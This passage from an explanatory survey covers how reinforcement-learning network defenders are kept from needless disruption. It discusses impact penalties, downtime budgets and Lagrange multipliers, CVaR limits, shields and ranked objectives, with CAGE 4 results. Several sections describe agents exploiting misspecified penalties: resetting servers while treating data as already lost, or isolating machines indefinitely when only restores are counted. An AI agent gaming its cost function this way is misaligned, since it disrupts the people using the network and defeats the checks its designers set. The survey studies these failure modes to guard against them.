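They also mention using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, instead of inaction. For the design office, this could be a rule that removes an intruder when there is good evidence of one and otherwise leaves the server alone. The agent would then lose points only for causing more harm than this mild response would have done, which is close to the definition of needless disruption. In the encryption example, the baseline would contain both sets of drawings, so erasing them would count as a loss even though the attacker was about to encrypt them. The difficulty is writing a rule that works well enough,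 because the damage from any attack it failed to stop would enter the baseline again.

A simulator could also run the same episode without the attacker and use that as the baseline. Employees would still create and delete files, but nobody would encrypt them. Successful defence would keep the network close to this baseline, and needless resets would move it away. The agent would also lose points for damage it could not have prevented, though this would not affect its choices. The method would be difficult to use outside a simulator.

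### Calculating and adjusting the penalty

Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) say this is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a representative sample instead. Attainable utility preservation is much more manageable because it needs one value estimate for each additional task. In one gridworld, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated tasks were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. They speculate that a small set of relevant tasks could work when the agent sees only part of its environment, as a network defender does.

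The penalty also requires a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In a gridworld, the researchers can compute this exactly. A defender would have to predict the actions of an attacker whose position and intentions it does not know. If it wrongly expected an imminent attack on the file server, it could again treat the drawings as already lost and reset the server without penalty.

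λ is also hard to choose. The agent ignores side effects if λ is too small and does nothing if it is too large. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and reducing it until the agent becomes effective. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could jump from an agent that never acts to one that does serious harm. They add that λ can be understood as enforcing an implied limit on side effects, which suggests setting that limit directly.

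*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent operates, using a statistical method guaranteed to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A network defender could use this method to limit how often it resets healthy servers, but someone would first have to determine which of the reset servers had been healthy.

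## Constraints and checks on disruptive actions

A designer can limit disruption directly instead of penalising it. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the designer measures disruption separately from the reward, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping average disruption within a set limit. Other methods check each action before the agent carries it out and block those that break a rule.

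### How a budget becomes a price

With one cost, the agent's problem is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ B

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost over an episode, and B is the budget. The cost could be host-steps offline, where one host-step is one machine out of service for one step. An agent can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Training programs often solve this problem by turning the budget into a price. The agent then maximises:

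L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − B)

The *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, is the number of points the agent loses for each unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average observed cost, Ĉ, with the budget and adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − B))

The step size, η, controls how fast the penalty changes. Suppose the budget is 5 host-steps offline per episode, the observed average is 20 and η is 0.1. The penalty rises from 0 to 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 1.5 points per host-step. If the average then falls to 12, still over budget, the penalty rises again, to 2.2. If the next average is 3, the penalty drops to 2.0. The penalty settles at the level where the average equals the budget, or at zero if the agent stays within the budget without it.

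The downtime penalty raises the break-even threshold. In the earlier server example, the restore penalty was 1 point and the threshold was 0.1, so the agent reset a server after every alarm, although only 20% of alarms were genuine. If each reset takes the server offline for two steps, a downtime penalty of 1.5 points per step adds 3 points to the restore penalty and raises the threshold to 0.4. The agent then needs stronger evidence than an ordinary alarm to justify a reset.

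However, if the agent averages 3 host-steps offline against a budget of 5, the penalty for disruption falls towards zero. The agent then has no reason to avoid the remaining resets, even if they all hit healthy machines. A designer could discourage these resets by keeping a small fixed penalty alongside the budget.

The penalty for disruptive actions also stops adjusting when training ends. If a real network produces more false alarms than the training environment did, the same policy can exceed the disruption budget every day. If the budget is too tight for any useful defence, the penalty keeps rising during training until the agent hardly defends at all.

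### Restore budgets in CAGE 4

Silva (2026) applied this method to CAGE 4 in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*. The five blue agents shared three budgets for each 500-step episode: 50 restores, 20 changes to traffic blocks and 10 restores without a visible alert. Silva describes these as test thresholds and expects each organisation to set its own.

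The table compares three kinds of defender, each trained three times and tested in 200 episodes per run. All three represent the network as a graph. C-MAPPO-GAT adds Lagrange multipliers and a fallback for when a budget runs out. ACD³-GAT also takes the remaining budgets as input and predicts how a compromise might spread.

| Defender | Average restores per episode | Episodes over the budget of 50 |
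|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT (reward only) | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | 48.2 | 13.8% |

This is strong evidence that a budget can change how often agents restore hosts. The reward-only total of 355 restores may be inflated, though, because Silva counts restore actions by name, and Rice and colleagues found that the simulator discards orders to agents that are still busy. If all 355 took place, the five agents spent about 71% of their time restoring hosts.

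The counts are also a rough measure of needless disruption. Like the restore penalty in CAGE 2, they treat every host alike. A restore counts as a false positive only if the agent sees no alert on any host it monitors. Resetting the design office's file server would therefore not count, because an alarm prompted it. Resetting a healthy server while an alert was active on a different machine would not count either.

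### Why an average permits a disastrous episode

Suppose an agent causes no downtime in 95 episodes out of 100 and 100 host-steps of downtime in each of the other five. It averages 5 host-steps per episode, so it meets an average budget of 5 even though it occasionally shuts down much of the office. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) likewise notes that a limit on expected cost does not directly ensure that any single run complies. For example, the ACD³-GAT defender met its budget on average but exceeded it in about one episode in seven.

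One alternative is a *chance constraint*, which limits how often a bad outcome occurs. A rule that at most 1% of episodes may exceed 20 host-steps offline would exclude the agent above, which exceeds that threshold in 5% of episodes. But this rule treats an episode with 21 host-steps offline the same as one with 2,000.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) accounts for the size of the harm by averaging it over a chosen share of the worst episodes. For the worst 5%, the agent above has a CVaR of 100. An agent that caused exactly 5 host-steps of downtime in every episode would have the same overall average but a CVaR of 5. A CVaR limit of 20 would therefore allow the second agent and rule out the first.

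However, few episodes contribute to the CVaR estimate. Out of 1,000 test episodes, only the worst 50 count towards a 5% CVaR, and a rare disaster might not occur in any of them.

CVaR also protects only against bad values of the quantity it averages. The CVaR term in Silva's ACD³-GAT selects the episode with the lowest return in each batch of eight, which is not necessarily the one with the most downtime. The term is meant to give that episode more influence on training, but the published formula subtracts a tenth of the episode's reward signal, which would give it slightly less.

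### Masks and shields

An *action mask* limits the agent to a list of the actions available at each step. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking actions that are impossible in the current state, so that agents do not waste training time on them. In CAGE 4, the simulator discards restore orders from busy agents but still deducts 1 point for each. A mask that hid restore orders from busy agents would prevent these deductions.

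They also mention a proposal to derive masks from preconditions, which are conditions that must hold before an action can begin. Preconditions could also protect data. If the agent had to copy every file changed since the last backup before resetting the file server, it would save the afternoon's drawings regardless of how the reward function scored their loss.

A *shield* does a similar job from outside the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a shield should change an action only when necessary:

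executed action = the policy's choice, if the shield allows it; otherwise, an action that the shield does allow

The agent should then learn from the executed action, as the textbook points out. Otherwise, it could credit a proposed reset with the good results of the milder action that replaced it.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, explain how to compute a shield from a logical rule. Suppose the rule is that the file server and its mirror must never both be offline. The program treats defence as a game in which the two sides take turns, and works backwards:

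1. It marks every state in which both machines are offline.
2. It marks any state in which the attacker is to move and has at least one move to a marked state.
3. It marks any state in which the defender is to move and every move leads to a marked state.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until there is nothing left to mark.

The shield allows only moves to unmarked states. For example, if an attacker controls the mirror and could shut it down on the next turn, the shield forbids resetting the file server. The reset alone would not break the rule, but the attacker could then break it by shutting down the mirror while the server was offline.

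Such a rule guarantees only the behaviour it specifies. Hsain and Almuhammadi applied their method to a small network and four variations of it. In all five, the defender had a strategy that never broke the rule. But when both sides learned to play within the rules, the defender kept an average of 80.7% of hosts clean on one variation and only 22.7% on another with a nearly identical structural profile. The method also assumes that both sides see the full state and that the result of every move is certain, neither of which holds for a real defender.

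When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, a shield can instead block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a gridworld with lava. Both kept violations low. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but continued to break the safety rule throughout training.

Small risks add up over a long episode. If each of 500 steps carried an independent 1% risk of a serious outage, at least one outage would be almost certain. At 0.1% per step, the chance would still be about 39%. These risks also have to be estimated. A shield can learn them from experience, but its estimates will improve only if it lets the agent try actions whose risks are still unclear.

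### Checking requirements before and after an action

Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, combine a learning agent with a program that tests its actions against logical requirements. Before the agent acts, the program checks whether the proposed action can meet the requirements whose outcome is predictable. If the action cannot meet them, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another in the same time step, without carrying out the first. After the agent acts, the program checks the remaining requirements against what happened and penalises any violation.

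They tested the system on simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, such as those in a smart power grid. Detectors give each device a risk score, and the agent reimages devices that score above a threshold. Reimaging resets a device, as a restore does. The agent can move the threshold, switch detectors on or off, reimage devices or do nothing. Its reward is:

R = −b_r·C_r − d_r·C_i + H_t·I_w − H_g·C_v

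Here b_r is the number of healthy devices reimaged and d_r is the total number reimaged. H_t is 1 if the agent removes the attacker from every device, and H_g is 1 if the attacker captures at least half of them. The other symbols are the costs and the incentive for ending the attack, I_w. Each reimaging therefore has a cost of C_i, plus C_r if the device was healthy.

This penalizes needless disruption more directly than any of the gyms described earlier. It depends on knowing which devices were healthy, and in this simulation the agent learns that only after reimaging them.

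Before an action, the program checks the detectors' expected energy use and whether each device has enough detectors switched on. It checks only after the action whether the loss from reimaging healthy devices is tolerable. The system therefore cannot prevent the first excessive round of reimaging, although the penalty can teach the agent to avoid another. The paper's claim to guarantee every requirement is too strong for those the program checks only afterwards.

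Dutta and colleagues tested the agent against three attackers. One spread at random, one chose its targets to keep risk scores low, and the third was equally stealthy but explored twice as many machines at once. In 99% of cases, the agent removed the attacker from every device before the attacker controlled half of them.

The 99% figure measures only containment. An agent that reimaged all 100 devices in the first step would also count as successful, though its reward would be lower. Dutta and colleagues do not report how many healthy devices their agent reimaged. They say that it stopped the third attacker fastest but used actions with comparatively high penalties to do so.

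### Requiring evidence before a disruptive step

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes C-MADF, a system that restricts the order in which an agent can act. C-MADF learns a graph of causes and effects from past network records and combines it with a predefined list of investigation stages to decide which stage can follow which. For example, the agent cannot go from an initial alert to ending the threat without first gathering evidence.

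Two policies then choose among the permitted actions. One earns reward mainly for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If they disagree strongly, or if the system gives its own explanation a low quality score, the system passes the decision to a person. When links in the graph are uncertain, it monitors more closely and may refer the decision to a person, but it does not ban actions outright.

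Zhang and colleagues tested how well C-MADF could tell attacks from harmless traffic in CICIoT2023, a public dataset of network traffic from connected devices. It caught 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. The false-positive rate rose to 59.4% without the causal graph and to 21.2% without the cautious policy.

These results measure the accuracy of labels and don't measure downtime. If intruders held one server in a hundred, as in the design office example, about 65% of the alarms from a detector with C-MADF's error rates would be false, compared with 84% for the original detector. If every alarm triggered a reset, most resets would still hit healthy servers.

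Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding a check before disruptive actions cannot increase the number of mistaken ones. This is true of any filter that only removes actions, but it can also remove necessary ones. Their other guarantees hold only if errors in the learned graph are limited, and they acknowledge that a fixed list of stages adapts poorly to unforeseen attacks.

### Ranking objectives instead of weighting them

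A designer who does not want to put a number on downtime could rank the objectives instead. O'Driscoll and colleagues describe *lexicographic* methods, which optimise the most important objective first and use the next one only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first.

Ranking the objectives in a strict order avoids weights by making the first objective infinitely more important than the second. An agent that ranks security first would reset the file server for the slightest reduction in expected intrusion, however many people it interrupted, while one that ranks availability first might leave an intruder in place to avoid a one-minute outage.

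For example, one policy that O'Driscoll and colleagues trained gave users far more access than the most secure policy, with a security loss only 8% greater. A strict security-first rule would rule it out. A rule that allowed any security score within 10% of the best, then maximised access, would select it. But someone has to justify the 10% tolerance, which also turns the ranking into something close to a constraint.

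### When limits cause harm

A cost function can be misspecified in the same ways as a reward. If the budget counts only restores, an agent can isolate machines instead and leave them offline indefinitely. If it counts host-steps, it leaves out how many people use each host. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner with a strict budget for the cost and complexity of security measures, but a plan could stay well within that budget and still disrupt the people who use the network.

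Hard limits can also block necessary actions. When the restore budget of ACD³-GAT runs out, its shield prevents further restores, even if an intruder has just taken over a critical server. Reopening a link counts against the traffic-block budget, as closing one does. If the twentieth change cuts staff off from a service they need, no agent can reconnect them before the episode ends.

The shield does not guarantee compliance either. It checks the remaining budget before each agent acts, so if one restore remained and all five agents ordered one in the same step, the total could reach 54. This may explain some of the episodes in which ACD³-GAT exceeded its limit.

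False alarms can use up a restore budget before a real attack begins. At its usual rate of about 77 restores per episode, the CAGE 4 defender KEEP would use up a budget of 50 around step 325 and have none left for the last 175 steps. An attacker who knew about the budget could trigger false alarms until it ran out, then break in.

An agent that can see its remaining budget, as ACD³-GAT can, may learn to save restores for when the evidence is stronger. Operators could also reserve part of the budget for critical servers or let a person authorise extra restores. Each of these changes weakens the limit but means that it blocks fewer justified responses.

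### Who has to choose the numbers

Penalties and constraints both require someone to decide how much disruption is acceptable, but they put the question in different terms.

| Method | What someone must choose | Who is best placed to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Points lost per reset or step offline, relative to the harm from an intruder | The reward's designer, with security staff and users |
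| Average budget | Total downtime allowed per episode | The people responsible for the service |
| CVaR limit | The share of episodes to treat as the worst, and their average downtime | The people responsible for the service, with risk specialists |
| Mask or shield | Forbidden actions or states, and any tolerated risk | The engineers who run the network |
| Ranked objectives | The order, and any tolerance | Senior managers |

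A budget is often the easiest constraint to discuss, since a manager can say how many hours of downtime are acceptable without knowing what a point of reward means. The recovery limits in a contingency plan are a natural starting point, but converting them into a budget for training takes some care. An organisation might set its limit for a whole year, in which attacks are rare, whereas most training episodes contain an attack. A budget large enough for those episodes could permit many needless resets on days without an attack.

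The final value of λ, the penalty for downtime, helps check the choice of budget. Suppose λ settles at 2 points per host-step and the agent loses 1 point for each step that an intruder controls a server. One host-step of downtime then counts as much as two steps of intruder control. If the people responsible for the network consider that unreasonable, they can change the budget and retrain the agent.
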